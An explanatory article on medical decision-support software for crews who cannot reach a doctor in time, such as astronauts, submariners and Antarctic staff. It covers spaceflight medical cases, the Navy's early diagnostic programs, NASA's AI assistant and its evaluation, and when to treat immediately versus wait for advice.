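# Medical AI without real-time human contact: safety and assurance when consultation is delayed or impossible

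## What does medicine look like when no doctor can be reached in time?

Some people, such as astronauts, submarine crews and those who winter in Antarctica, live and work where they cannot get a doctor's advice in time for it to help. Medical AI for such places does part of the absent doctor's work by suggesting diagnoses, recommending treatment and monitoring for early signs of illness. In some devices it also adjusts a treatment by itself. This software is harder to make safe than hospital software because there may be nobody qualified to catch a wrong answer, for example on a ship bound for Mars. A hospital clinician can usually question the output, call a colleague, order another test or send the patient elsewhere.

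Software that gives patient-specific help with diagnosis, treatment or monitoring is commonly called a clinical decision support system. The person who uses it on site is the onboard caregiver, who is often not a physician. NASA calls this person the crew medical officer.

On the International Space Station, the crew medical officer does little alone. Russell, Burian and colleagues (2023) describe the support from the ground in *The value of a spaceflight clinical decision support system*. A flight surgeon, the doctor assigned to the mission, has a console in Houston, can speak to the crew directly and holds a private medical conference with each astronaut every week. A biomedical engineer there monitors data from the station. A large team of specialists supports them both, and between them the specialists have to cover more than 100 medical conditions relevant to spaceflight. If a physician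 is aboard, they serve as medical officer, but the role more commonly goes to a non-physician with about 40 hours of medical training, which is enough because the expertise is on the ground.

### The delays, and four separate losses

Whether guidance of this kind can work depends first on the round-trip delay, the time between sending a question and receiving the earliest possible answer, excluding the time the experts need to think. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so better equipment cannot reduce the delay below the time light takes to make the trip. If the one-way delay is $d$ and the experts think for a time $t$, their advice arrives $2d + t$ after the question was sent, and it is based on the patient's condition at the time of sending. With a one-way delay of 20 minutes and ten minutes of thought, the advice is based on information that is 50 minutes old when it arrives.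 Taking a medical history takes longer because each question depends on the last answer. Ten exchanges at 40 minutes each take 6 hours and 40 minutes.

*Enabling Human Space Exploration Missions Through Progressively Earth Independent Medical Operations (EIMO)* (Levin, Steller and colleagues, 2023) compares communication, evacuation and resupply for the space station, the Moon and Mars. *Neck‐vein thrombosis during spaceflight* (Limper and Jordan, 2025) gives similar evacuation times. The table adds other settings to these. Its entries for Antarctica and submarines are rough because practice differs between stations and between navies.

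| Setting | One-way delay | Round-trip delay | Evacuation | Resupply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | Under a second | About a second | Under 24 hours | Cargo ships, at fairly short notice |
| Moon | About 1.3 seconds for light alone | Up to 10 seconds with equipment lag | 6 to 14 days | Much rarer than for the station |
| Mars | About 3 to 23 minutes | About 6 to 46 minutes | None before the planned return | Practically none |
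| Mars behind the Sun | Link poor or absent, for about two weeks | The same | None | None |
| Antarctic station in winter | Under a second while a satellite link is up | About a second | Days to months, depending on weather and darkness | Often none until spring |
| Submerged submarine | Hours to days or more, if the boat keeps radio silence | The same | Hours to days, if the boat may surface or make for port | Usually none on patrol |
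| Nearest star | About 4.2 years | About 8.5 years | None | None |
| Permanent isolation | No message arrives | No answer arrives | None | None |

Discussions of remote medicine often treat all this as one problem called distance. It is at least four, and they come apart.

Levin and colleagues point out that a doctor on Earth can still help with urgent decisions on the Moon, but that a lag of several seconds already makes it difficult to talk someone through a procedure. On Mars, the delay is too long for either kind of help when care is urgent. Present deep-space links are also too slow to carry high-resolution images or video in a medically useful time, so even a patient who could wait an hour for an opinion may not get one based on good images.

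The time it takes to evacuate a patient determines how long the equipment on site has to sustain them. The station's medical kit can be modest because it only has to support a patient for the hours before they reach a hospital, while a kit on Mars has to do so for the rest of the mission.

Without resupply, treating one patient uses up supplies the next may need. Many critical drugs also have a shelf life shorter than a Mars mission. Levin and colleagues add that radiation, humidity and high carbon dioxide can alter these drugs chemically.

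Laboratory support covers the hospital scanners, blood tests and sample analysis that a small outpost lacks. It is easy to overlook when discussing AI, but a program can work only from the measurements that someone has been able to take.

An Antarctic doctor in midwinter may be able to hold a video call with a surgeon but have no way to fly the patient out. A submarine captain under radio silence can't call a surgeon but may be able to evacuate the patient if the mission allows the boat to surface. A Mars crew can't have a live conversation with a doctor on Earth, evacuate a patient, or get more drugs or equipment in time. Software can make up for a good part of the lost conversation. It can also help a crew ration drugs or choose the most informative test available, but it can't supply a missing drug or scanner. Claims that AI could "replace" the doctor on Earth usually concern only the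 conversation.

### Two patients on the space station

The losses are easier to see in cases where the crew still had full support from Earth. In a case that physicians reported in 2020, an astronaut about two months into a six-month stay was scanning their own neck with ultrasound for a study of how body fluids shift in weightlessness. The images showed what looked like a clot blocking the left internal jugular vein, though the astronaut had felt nothing. Such a clot can travel to the lungs and kill.

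NASA consulted Stephan Moll, a clot specialist at the University of North Carolina, as described in UNC-Chapel Hill's *The ultimate telemedicine*. The usual treatment on Earth is at least three months of blood thinners. These raise the risk of bleeding after an injury, and the station has no emergency room. Moll and the NASA doctors decided to treat anyway, but had only a small stock of the injectable drug enoxaparin. The dose was 1.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight once a day, later cut to 1 milligram per kilogram to make the supply last, according to Harris, Arya and colleagues (2023) in *Pathophysiology, risk, diagnosis, and management of venous thrombosis in space*. After about six weeks, a cargo ship brought apixaban, a blood thinner in tablet form. Treatment ran for more than 90 days. During that time, the astronaut repeated the neck scans with directions from a radiology team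 on Earth, and talked to Moll by email and telephone. The astronaut stopped the drug four days before the return, in case of injury on landing. According to Limper and Jordan, the clot had gone ten days after landing.

A Mars-length delay would have done little harm to the main decision, which took careful thought and did not have to be made in minutes. It would have done more harm to the scans, because remote sonographers can correct an untrained operator only if they see the image as it forms. Harris and colleagues explain that the astronaut has to press the probe by hand, that controlling the pressure is hard in weightlessness, and that pressing in the wrong place on the neck can make blood pressure and heart rate drop in sensitive people. On the dosing the team chose, a crew with the same kit and no cargo ship would have run out of enoxaparin less than halfway through a three-month course.

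Some scientists also question the diagnosis, according to Limper and Jordan, because nobody pressed on the vein to see whether it would collapse (the standard ultrasound test for a clot) and disturbed blood flow can look similar. D-dimer, a blood test that doctors on Earth use to help rule out clots, was not available in space. Without further tests, the same images would have been just as ambiguous for a program. NASA has since recorded obstructive clots in a very small number of crew members, according to its *Risk of Venous Thromboembolism During Spaceflight*, and its experts have drawn up an algorithm that crews can take with them for assessing and treating clots in flight.

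The second patient was Mike Fincke, a NASA astronaut on the Crew-11 mission. On 7 January 2026 he was eating dinner on the station when he found he could not speak. The episode was painless and lasted roughly 20 minutes, and his crewmates called the flight surgeons at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He suddenly couldn't speak in space* (2026). Mint's *This NASA astronaut suddenly couldn't speak in space* reports that no physician was aboard. The crew used the station's ultrasound machine, and Fincke's condition soon stabilised.

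The next day, NASA decided to bring all four members of Crew-11 home. Fincke later said the purpose was "advanced medical imaging not available on the space station", as quoted in Scientific American's *NASA identifies which astronaut triggered the unprecedented medical evacuation of the ISS* (2026). NASA managers did not class the return as an emergency. The capsule left on 14 January and was in the Pacific less than 11 hours later, Storey reports in *NASA astronaut describes ordeal of first-ever medical evacuation from ISS*. It was the first time a medical problem had cut short a US space mission. The problem also led NASA to cancel a spacewalk and left three people to run the station until replacements arrived in February, according to Dinner (2026) in *NASA reveals the astronaut who required 1st medical evacuation*.

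In this case the crew could talk to flight surgeons and got prompt advice. They lacked laboratory support, but evacuation made up for that. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said he did not think a doctor on board would have changed the outcome, although he thought medical professionals would be a useful addition on a Mars mission. That seems plausible for this case, and the same reasoning applies to a very good diagnostic program, which would have had an ultrasound image, some vital signs and a patient who by then felt fine. Even with hospital tests, doctors had excluded a heart attack and a stroke but still had not found a cause by August 2026, according to *離奇失語 NASA太空人芬克退役* (2026) in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報. On the way to Mars, the crew would have had to decide without the scans whether to treat him and whether to let him keep working.

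Better equipment may narrow this gap. *Astronauts take first X-rays in space* (Paul, July 2026) reports that a SpaceX crew X-rayed a hand and other body parts in orbit. But plain X-rays still fall far short of the imaging a hospital would use to look for the cause of a sudden loss of speech.

### Earth-independent medical operations

NASA's plan for missions beyond the reach of this support is called Earth-independent medical operations. Levin and colleagues define it as "the transition of medical primacy from terrestrial to space-based assets", meaning that medical authority and capability move from the ground to the crew as distance grows. The definition came from a two-day meeting in June 2022 of 30 specialists with NASA ties, including physicians, engineers, former flight controllers and a physician astronaut. People on Earth keep the work that can be done early or slowly, such as screening,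 planning and prevention, and specialists continue to advise where time allows. The crew takes over care on board, the response to unexpected illness, and whatever happens while the link is slow or down. Easter, Lehnhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Earth Independent Medical Operations (EIMO)*, note that on interplanetary missions access to advice gets worse when the Sun is between the crew and Earth or during long dust storms.

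The emphasis on a gradual transfer was a correction to NASA's 2014 medical standard, which sorted missions into six levels of care, mainly by duration. A lunar stay of more than 210 days and an expedition to Mars therefore fell under the same rules, including a requirement for a caregiver trained to physician level. Levin and colleagues object that the Moon and Mars differ greatly in communication, evacuation and resupply. In 2022 NASA dropped the levels and asked planners to derive each mission's medical system from a computer model of that mission's risks.

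Sending a doctor with the crew helps less than one might expect. Russell and colleagues argue that even two or three physicians would not have the breadth of expertise for a mission of several years, and that every extra hour of medical training takes time from spacewalks, repairs or science. The doctor may also fall ill, so Levin and colleagues conclude that a Mars crew needs either a deputy with similar training or a medical system that can support the others almost unaided.

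The guideline *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) during spaceflight* (Hinkelbein, Kerkhoff and colleagues, 2020) estimates about one medical emergency per Mars mission. It multiplies the general population's rate of 0.06 emergencies per person per year by six people and 2.74 years, which gives 0.99. (It equates 2.74 years with 900 days, but 2.74 years is closer to 1,000 days, and 900 days would give about 0.9.) Astronauts are healthier than the general population, however, and the same guideline cites a newer estimate, for missions in low Earth orbit, of 0.017 events per person per year serious enough to require evacuation. Applied to the same Mars crew and duration, that rate gives 0.28 events, or a little more than one for every four missions.

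Levin and colleagues want a decision support system that keeps records and inventory, monitors the crew for early signs of trouble, helps with diagnosis, suggests treatments and guides the caregiver through procedures. Their paper is a high-level statement by experts of what such a system should do, and it does not include a trial of one. They say the necessary level of onboard support did not yet exist when they wrote. NASA has since begun work on a digital assistant for crew medical officers.

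The word "autonomous" causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. Russell and colleagues call an operation autonomous when the crew carries out clinical tasks without real-time support from mission control. Engineers more often use the word for a machine that acts without a person. A crew that treats a collapsed lung with on-screen guidance is autonomous in the first sense. A pump that sets its own insulin dose is autonomous in the second, even if its wearer lives next door to a hospital. The two senses raise different safety questions, so it helps to check each time whether the word refers to the machine, the crew or both.

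### Delays of years

NASA still plans on the assumption that the crew can get an answer from Earth within the hour most of the time, and that they will come home. Neither assumption holds in the last two rows of the table. At the nearest star, a reply to a question about a patient would take about eight and a half years, and by then the patient would long since have recovered, died or become chronically ill. Messages that did not depend on any one patient's condition, such as a new treatment guideline or a warning about a software fault, could still be useful, though each would be more than four years old when it arrived. In permanent isolation, no messages would arrive at all.

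Nobody has practised medicine under such conditions, and no experiment has come close to reproducing them. They are a hypothetical extreme, useful to consider because waiting for help is not an option. Any account of them must extrapolate from places where help existed, even if it was minutes, days or months away.

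## How well do current AI systems diagnose and advise on their own?

The US Navy and NASA have built diagnostic software for crews who may be unable to reach a doctor. The Navy's programs, from the 1970s and 1980s, handled only abdominal and chest pain, but the Navy tested them on real patients and took the first one to sea. NASA's current assistant uses language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and can respond to almost any complaint. However, NASA has published scores for it from three scripted cases, weaker evidence than the Navy had for its much simpler programs.

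### How the early programs worked

The Navy started from a program written at the University of Leeds in England. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) compared the program with doctors on 304 patients with sudden abdominal pain. The program was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient.

It used Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence comes in. For each disease on its list, the program started with how common the disease had been among past patients. It then raised or lowered that figure according to how often patients with the disease had shown each finding, such as vomiting or a tender spot. In its simplest form, for a disease $D$ and findings $F_1$ to $F_n$, the calculation is

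$$P(D \mid F_1,\dots,F_n) = \frac{P(D)\,\prod_i P(F_i \mid D)}{\sum_{D'} P(D')\,\prod_i P(F_i \mid D')}$$

where the sum runs over every disease on the list.

This form treats findings as independent among patients with the same disease. Many findings occur together, so the calculation counts some evidence more than once and produces probabilities that are too extreme. The probabilities must also add up to 100% across the listed diseases, so a patient whose illness is not on the list still gets one of the listed diagnoses, sometimes with a high probability.

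Figures from a later Navy program for chest pain show what an update looks like. Luria, Southerland and Stetson (1990), in *A Clinical Trial of a Computer Diagnosis Program for Chest Pain*, ran it on 132 emergency patients aged 15 to 50 at three naval hospitals. Nine turned out to have had a heart attack, so the starting probability was 9 in 132, or about 7%. The program gave a heart diagnosis (a heart attack, or angina, which is chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart) to 8 of those 9 and to 17 of the other 123. This warning was therefore about 6.4 times as common among the heart-attack patients as among the rest:

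$$\frac{8/9}{17/123} \approx 6.4$$

Multiplying the starting odds of 9 to 123 by this ratio gives odds of 8 to 17, a probability of 8 in 25 (32%). For patients without the warning, the probability fell to 1 in 107 (just under 1%).

The answer depends heavily on the starting probability. If only 1 in 100 sailors who reported chest pain at sea were having a heart attack, the same warning would raise the probability to about 6%, so more than nine in ten warnings would be false alarms.

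### The submarine trials

On most nuclear submarines, the only medical caregiver was a hospital corpsman, a sailor with roughly a paramedic's training and little clinical experience. The corpsman had no X-rays and often could not contact anyone ashore. Evacuating a patient by helicopter could end the mission, and the transfer could kill the patient. The Navy began with abdominal pain because it was the most frequent complaint among those evacuated.

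*An Evaluation of a Computer Based Medical Diagnostic/Information System for Nuclear Submarines* (Ryack, Henderson and colleagues, 1979) reports the first tests. Corpsmen in the last phase of their training had about eight hours of instruction in the system, then examined patients in the emergency room of a naval hospital in San Diego and filled in a data sheet for each. The researchers later entered the sheets into the computer and counted any disease with a probability above 50% as the computer's diagnosis. If no disease reached 50%, they recorded "non-specific abdominal pain", a category for pain that does not require evacuation.

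Of 133 usable cases, the program got 61.6% right and the emergency room physicians 73.7%. Its results varied greatly by disease.

| Final diagnosis | Program right | Physicians right |
|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 77.8% | 100% |
| Inflamed gallbladder | 57.1% | 71.4% |
| Blocked small bowel | 25% | 75% |
| Renal colic (typically a kidney stone) | 25% | 100% |
| Dyspepsia | 55% | 30% |
| Non-specific pain | 62.0% | 74.6% |

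Ryack and colleagues also worked out how each diagnosis would have affected the decision to evacuate. Following the program would have sent 18.0% of patients ashore unnecessarily, compared with 10.3% for the physicians' diagnoses. It would also have kept 5.3% aboard who needed to leave, or about seven people, compared with 0.6%, or about one, for the physicians. The second error is more dangerous, and readers can't detect it from the program's overall accuracy. Ryack and colleagues were less worried about unnecessary evacuations because a corpsman would normally watch a patient for some time before requesting one, and the right diagnosis would become clearer as the illness developed.

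A second experiment, at a clinic in Virginia, measured how well corpsmen diagnosed patients without the computer. They were right in 83.3% of 42 cases, a higher rate than either the program or the physicians achieved in San Diego. However, 35 of the 42 patients had non-specific pain, so a corpsman who gave everyone that diagnosis would also have been right in 83.3% of cases. The corpsmen identified the disease in only two of the seven patients who had a specific one. The program had identified 61.3% of specific diseases in San Diego, although in different patients.

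The program had done far worse for the Navy than for its inventors, and Ryack and colleagues suspected that differences between the patients were part of the reason. The Leeds figures came from people of any age, most of whom a doctor had already seen and referred to hospital, while the Navy's patients were between 14 and 60 and had not yet seen a doctor. Such a difference between the cases used to build a model and the cases it is later used on is called distribution shift. The corpsmen's inexperience probably contributed too. They may have missed findings or recorded them wrongly, and the program could only calculate from what they entered.

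The Navy then had de Dombal adapt the program for submariners and sent it to sea. *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Program for Acute Abdominal Pain* (Osborne, 1983) describes the first 15 months. Corpsmen on 51 submarines had the program, while those on another 52 had only the data sheet and a manual. The laboratory later ran the program on the second group's cases. The corpsmen sent in just 30 cases, and visits to the boats showed that 80 to 90% of cases had gone unreported, largely because of the paperwork and worries about how the Navy would use the information.

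Twenty-six of the 30 cases had full records. A count from Osborne's case list shows that the program and the corpsmen each matched the final diagnosis in 19 of them. Among the eight patients who were evacuated, the program was right about four and the corpsmen about three. Osborne warned that the numbers were too small to support a conclusion either way.

The list raises doubt about using such a program as a second opinion. On the submarines that had it, the corpsman's first diagnosis was wrong five times, and each time the program gave the same wrong answer. The one time they disagreed, the corpsman was right. This isn't very surprising, since the program had only the corpsman's findings to work with. It might have helped on a submarine without it, where a corpsman suspected appendicitis and the patient was evacuated. When the program was later run on the same data sheet, it correctly gave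 non-specific pain as the diagnosis.

In one of the five shared errors, a sailor was vomiting blood from an ulcer. Bleeding ulcers were not among the program's six categories, and the program put the probability of non-specific pain above 95%. Following that result would have meant keeping him on board. The corpsman agreed that the abdomen itself seemed harmless, but he recommended evacuation because he knew that vomiting blood is serious. The sailor recovered ashore after several units of blood.

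The program first ran on a desktop computer that corpsmen on most boats could seldom get to, according to *ABDX* (Southerland and Fisherkeller, 1987), the user's manual for a later version. The later version ran on ordinary personal computers, asked 37 questions and used data from almost 1,000 past patients similar to submariners. It also included treatment instructions that used only the drugs and materials on board.

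The Navy's program came closer to matching doctors on chest pain. Luria and colleagues found that it was right in 72% of cases and emergency room physicians in 79%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The physicians also had electrocardiograms, blood tests and X-rays. The overall figure is again misleading, because 108 of the 132 patients had non-specific pain. Giving everyone that diagnosis would have been right 82% of the time but would have missed every heart attack. The program correctly identified only three of the nine heart attacks, but it classified five others as angina, which would still have alerted a corpsman to a heart problem.

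Luria and colleagues also point out that a diagnostic aid is useful only if it is more accurate than the person it is meant to help. On a submarine, that person is the corpsman, so comparing the program with physicians showed only that it was "not wildly inaccurate". The same standard applies to any system for a crew without a doctor. Such a system could be well worth having even if it does worse than a physician, but it could also score well in tests and add nothing to what the caregiver already knew.

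### Why the Leeds program fell out of favour

Hospitals on land had a similar experience in a much larger study. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared care before and after eight centres introduced the Leeds system, covering 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors. The accuracy of initial diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3%. This is a large gain, but it's hard to tell from a before-and-after comparison which of the changes produced it.

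The program itself seems not to have been the main cause of the improvement in patient care. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, Sutton (1989) tested it on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48 to 59% of cases, an amended version in 56 to 62%, and the clinicians in 65%. Sutton concluded that systems based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. Sutton's review of the same year, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, attributed much of the improvement to the standard form that doctors filled in, and some of it to the feedback they received on their results. In *How does computer-aided diagnosis improve the management of acute abdominal pain?*, Wellwood, Johannessen and Spiegelhalter (1992) studied 5,193 patients from one hospital and found that the main benefit of the forms and the computer together was that doctors recognised non-specific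 pain early and accurately.

The sea trials fit this explanation. Everyone who used the Navy's data sheet found it helpful, including corpsmen who had no access to the program. One of them used its wording in a radio message about a sick crew member and was praised for the message's completeness. A trial that compares a new AI system with no help could therefore credit the AI with benefits that a good paper form would have achieved.

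### NASA's digital assistant

NASA worked with Google to build the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, which some of its developers call "Doc in a Box". In *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space*, Kelly (2025), a Google vice president, describes it as a proof of concept that could help astronauts diagnose and treat symptoms when they are out of contact with doctors on Earth.

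The assistant consists of several cooperating agents, each a language model with its own instructions and task. An agent can look things up or pass results to other agents. The slides for *Doc-in-a Box* (Garcia, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) show agents in the roles of nurse, laboratory technician, pharmacist, imaging specialist and manager. The plan is for the system to draw on medical and drug databases, vital signs, ultrasound images, laboratory results and notes. It would also use data from the ship's sensors to account for cabin air and crew members' radiation exposure, which a hospital program would rarely need to consider.

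For a ship with a poor link to Earth, the model also has to run on board. Garcia and colleagues switched from a medical model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to a general one with 24 billion from the French company Mistral. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, loading the larger model takes 140 gigabytes of memory and loading the smaller one takes 48. The Nvidia A100 processor in the team's portable server comes with at most 80 gigabytes. Developers can compress a large model to fit, but this usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

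This limit also affects how much a Mars crew can conclude from the scores of the best commercial chatbots. Those models run in data centres on Earth, so results from models small enough to carry matter most to the crew.

The first version of the assistant ran in Google's cloud, so it needed a connection to Earth. The team has since moved it to hardware that needs no outside connection, according to Red Hat, the software company that backs RamaLama, the tool used to run it. The team is testing it on the ground, on a twin of the Spaceborne Computer aboard the space station. One model handles text and another interprets images. After these tests, the team plans to demonstrate the system to NASA's leadership, who will decide its next step. Red Hat's account is a supplier's description of its own product and gives no figures for medical accuracy.

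NASA has also arranged to use material from UpToDate, a reference work many doctors consult, to improve the assistant's answers, and has connected the assistant to a handheld ultrasound scanner. In *NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology to Mitigate Exploration Medical Risk*, Le (2026) reports that AI guidance allowed complex diagnostic scans during a simulated space mission with less need for help from Earth. On a Mars mission, such guidance could replace the radiology team that directed the astronaut with the suspected neck clot. But Le does not report how often the guided scans were usable or how often they were read correctly.

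Google and NASA are also working on a robot, still at the proof-of-concept stage, that could fetch and set up equipment. TechRadar's *Google is building NASA a robot doctor for use on future deep space missions* reports that the robot found and moved a medical bag in 85% of laboratory trials. In Google's example, an astronaut has severe back pain that may come from a kidney stone. The robot brings the ultrasound machine and helps to position it, and the medical officer examines the images and decides what to do. If the robot's part took four steps and it managed each one 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete the whole sequence only about 52% of the time, though a mistake such as dropping a bag is usually easy to correct. TechRadar also notes that the bag test doesn't show whether the robot could help with an examination.

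### What the scores measure

NASA tested the assistant with the objective structured clinical examination, which medical schools use. A student sees a patient, usually an actor with a script, and an examiner marks the student against a checklist. In NASA's version, a volunteer playing the crew medical officer worked through each case with the assistant, and physicians scored the result.

Nelson, Al and colleagues (2025) presented early scores that February in *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE) of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Clinical Decision Support System*. Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, scored 75%. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 78.5%, even though the team's hardware could run only its smallest version, with 8 billion parameters. The smaller model's score is encouraging for anyone who needs a model to fit on a ship, but the test was so small that the 3.5-point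 gap could easily be chance.

At a meeting in June, Nelson and colleagues reported scores for Llama 3.1 on three cases: 88% for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for flank pain. Garcia and colleagues reported "77-88% accuracy vs. physician" at the same meeting. The highest figure is 88% in both presentations, but the lowest figures differ, and neither set of slides explains why. The teams may have scored different models, since Garcia and colleagues describe the Mistral version and Nelson and colleagues the Llama one.

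The scores of 88, 80 and 74% are shares of the marks on a checklist. The Jerusalem Post called them "diagnostic accuracy", but they can't be the share of diagnoses the assistant got right, because there was only one case of each kind. The February version of the checklist had six parts: introduction, history, physical examination, clinical reasoning, treatment and communication. Nelson and colleagues do not say how the parts were weighted. If all six counted equally, a system could get no marks for clinical reasoning and full marks for everything else, and still score 83%.

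A single percentage also does not distinguish wrong advice from omitted advice. An assistant might lose a quarter of the marks because it did not ask about allergies, or because it recommended a dangerous dose. A caregiver with some training might notice the dose, but nothing on the screen would reveal a missing question. The Navy's figures on patients wrongly evacuated and wrongly kept aboard were more useful here because they described the consequences of each kind of error. NASA has published no such breakdown, although according to the abstract for Nelson and colleagues' June talk, the assistant scored better on diagnosis than on treatment and sometimes struggled with complex cases.

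The three scorers were an anaesthetist who specialises in pain, an obstetrician-gynaecologist, and a specialist in internal medicine who is also an astronaut. Nelson and colleagues report strong agreement, with correlations between scorers of 0.74 to nearly 1. But correlation measures whether scores rise and fall together, so two people's scores can correlate perfectly even if one always gives 20 points less than the other.

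Garcia and colleagues also write that modest-sized models gave accurate, concise answers "without hallucinations" (confident statements with no basis in fact). They don't say how many answers they checked or how they looked for errors. A few cases without hallucinations can't rule out a fault that appears in one conversation out of twenty, and a crew could have many more than twenty conversations in three years. Kelly's statement that the trials covered "a wide range of medical scenarios" is also hard to reconcile with the three cases for which NASA has published scores.

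The slides place this kind of test in Miller's pyramid, which ranks ways of assessing doctors. Multiple-choice questions are at the bottom and test whether someone knows the facts. Written cases come next and test whether they can apply those facts. The scripted examination is on the third level, where candidates show what they can do in a simulation. Performance with real patients is at the top. NASA's test is therefore a better guide to clinical work than a medical licensing exam score, but the Navy's trials in hospitals and at sea were already on the top level.

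The scripted cases also give the assistant an advantage that the corpsmen's program did not have, because the script contains the right findings and the volunteer only has to pass them on. At sea, some findings may have been wrong before they reached the computer. Nelson and colleagues also write that the "Prompt is EVERYthing", referring to the written instructions that tell the model how to behave. If so, changing either the model or its instructions could change the scores.

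The models in these tests date from 2024 or early 2025. Open models have improved since, so the scores probably understate how well a model that a crew could carry now would perform. Le's May 2026 summary of the project contains no newer scores.

### Emergencies are missing from the tests

An ankle injury, an earache and flank pain are plausible problems on a long mission, but they usually leave time to think. To identify problems that do not, Garcia-Gomez (2021), in *Basic principles and concept design of a real-time clinical decision support system*, asked three doctors with emergency experience to review a list of 100 conditions that could threaten a space mission. The doctors marked those that can kill, appear suddenly even in healthy people under monitoring, and need attention within 15 minutes.

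Depending on the doctor, between 14 and 32 conditions met all of these criteria. All three doctors agreed on only eight: heart attack or angina, severe allergic reaction, chest injury, electric shock, seizures, cardiac arrest, shock from blood loss after an injury, and shock from damage to the nervous system. None of NASA's three cases is on that list. The doctors' disagreement also makes it harder to score an AI against expert judgement, because on many conditions the result would depend on which expert did the scoring.

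Garcia-Gomez lists no need to choose between possible diagnoses for four of the eight emergencies. In a severe allergic reaction or after an electric shock, for example, it is usually obvious what has happened. All eight require a treatment plan, which is the part where NASA's assistant scored lower. Garcia-Gomez proposes software that would judge urgency, identify possible diagnoses and plan treatment around the supplies on board, adjusting its predictions as the crew's bodies change in space. His paper presents only a design, so it does not show whether software would do these things well enough.

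## When should the system act at once, and when should it wait for advice?

When someone falls ill on the way to Mars, the crew can treat them at once or send the case to Earth and wait for an answer. Waiting may lead to a better decision, but the patient may get worse in the meantime. Since the 1970s, doctors have had a simple formula for deciding when to treat. An onboard system could use the same formula if it also accounted for the harm that waiting could cause.

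### How likely must a disease be before treatment makes sense?

In 1975 the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable a disease has to be before treating it does more good than harm. Let $P$ be the probability that the patient has the disease, $B$ the benefit of treating someone who has it, and $H$ the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment then has an expected benefit of $P \times B$ and an expected harm of $(1-P) \times H$. The benefit is larger when

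$$P > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

Suppose a crew member has taken a blow to the chest, is struggling to breathe and has falling blood pressure. One possible cause is a tension pneumothorax, which can kill within minutes. Air leaks from a damaged lung and builds up in the chest until the heart can't fill properly. The emergency treatment is to push a needle through the chest wall to let the air out, but in a patient without trapped air the needle may puncture a healthy lung. If the benefit to a patient with trapped air is 45 units and the harm to a patient without it is 5 (both figures are invented), the needle is worth using when the probability of trapped air is above 5 in 50, or 10%. At a probability of 30%, the patient probably has something else, but the crew should still use the needle because its expected benefit is 13.5 units and its expected harm is 3.5.

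Now suppose the patient is stable and comfortable on oxygen. The needle would provide less benefit, perhaps 5 units, because a partly collapsed lung can recover without it. The threshold rises to 50%, so a 30% probability no longer justifies the needle.

The US Navy's researchers used a 50% cut-off for their program's diagnoses, but that cut-off would be right for treatment decisions only when the harm and benefit of treatment were equal. If software recommended treatment only for the most probable disease, some patients would die of less probable diseases that the crew could have treated.

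Thresholds also depend on where the patient is. A hospital can usually treat a punctured lung, but the same complication could be far more serious on a ship, which raises $H$. The benefit may also be smaller if the treatment needs follow-up care that the crew can't give. Developers therefore can't simply copy thresholds from hospital guidelines.

### What waiting costs

Pauker and Kassirer's formula compares treating with not treating. A crew with a radio link can also wait for advice, but waiting makes sense only if the expected gain from the advice is greater than the harm to the patient from the delay.

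Suppose the crew and its software choose the right treatment 80% of the time, advice from Earth would raise this to 92%, and a wrong choice costs 10 units. Deciding alone then has an expected cost of 0.20 × 10 = 2 units, and deciding with advice has an expected cost of 0.08 × 10 = 0.8, so the advice is worth 1.2 units. If the patient loses $r$ units per hour and the wait lasts $T$ hours, waiting is worthwhile when

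$$rT < (0.92 - 0.80) \times 10 = 1.2$$

The table shows the rate of deterioration at which waiting stops being worthwhile. The two Mars rows include ten minutes for the experts to think.

| Exchange | Wait | Break-even rate | Time for the patient to lose 10 units at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars at its closest | 16 minutes | 4.5 units per hour | 2.2 hours |
| Mars, 20 minutes each way | 50 minutes | 1.44 units per hour | 6.9 hours |
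| A reply that takes four hours | 4 hours | 0.3 units per hour | 33 hours |
| Nearest star | 8.5 years | 0.14 units per year | 71 years |

When advice takes 50 minutes to arrive, the crew should act alone if less than about seven hours of delay would harm the patient as much as a wrong choice would. Many illnesses develop more slowly than that. At the nearest star, the threshold is 71 years, which is longer than most adults have left to live.

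The accuracy figures are invented, and they are averages, but the crew has to decide about one patient. If the software correctly estimates a 97% chance that its chosen treatment is right for this patient, advice can add at most 0.3 units. Advice is also worth less if the doctors on Earth make the same mistakes as the crew. This could easily happen, because the doctors would depend on what the crew observed and sent, just as the Navy's program depended on the corpsmen's findings.

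Few illnesses get worse at a steady rate. A patient with a collapsed lung may be comfortable for an hour and then deteriorate suddenly. If that deterioration counts as 100 units of harm, the crew should not wait once the chance of it happening before the reply arrives exceeds 1.2%. Close monitoring makes waiting safer, as long as the treatment still works when started at the first sign of deterioration.

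The crew can often slow the deterioration as well. Russell and colleagues list stabilising the patient as one aim of emergency care, so that the software, the crew and the doctors on Earth have time for a full analysis. With oxygen, a patient who couldn't otherwise wait 50 minutes might be able to. The crew can also ask for advice without waiting for the answer, since asking takes only the time needed to prepare the question.

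### Urgent decisions and irreversible ones

In an emergency nobody has time to estimate all these quantities, so planners would need to sort the decisions before launch, for example by how long each can wait and how easily the crew can reverse it.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannot wait for a reply** | Act at once (give oxygen, start chest compressions) | Act if the probability is above the treatment threshold (put a needle into the chest) |
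| **Can wait for a reply** | Start, ask, and adjust when the reply comes (rest, a change of diet) | Wait (a planned operation, the last course of a scarce drug) |

The scarce drug is in the last cell because the next patient may need it. The drug's effects may wear off within a day, but the crew can't replace the dose without resupply.
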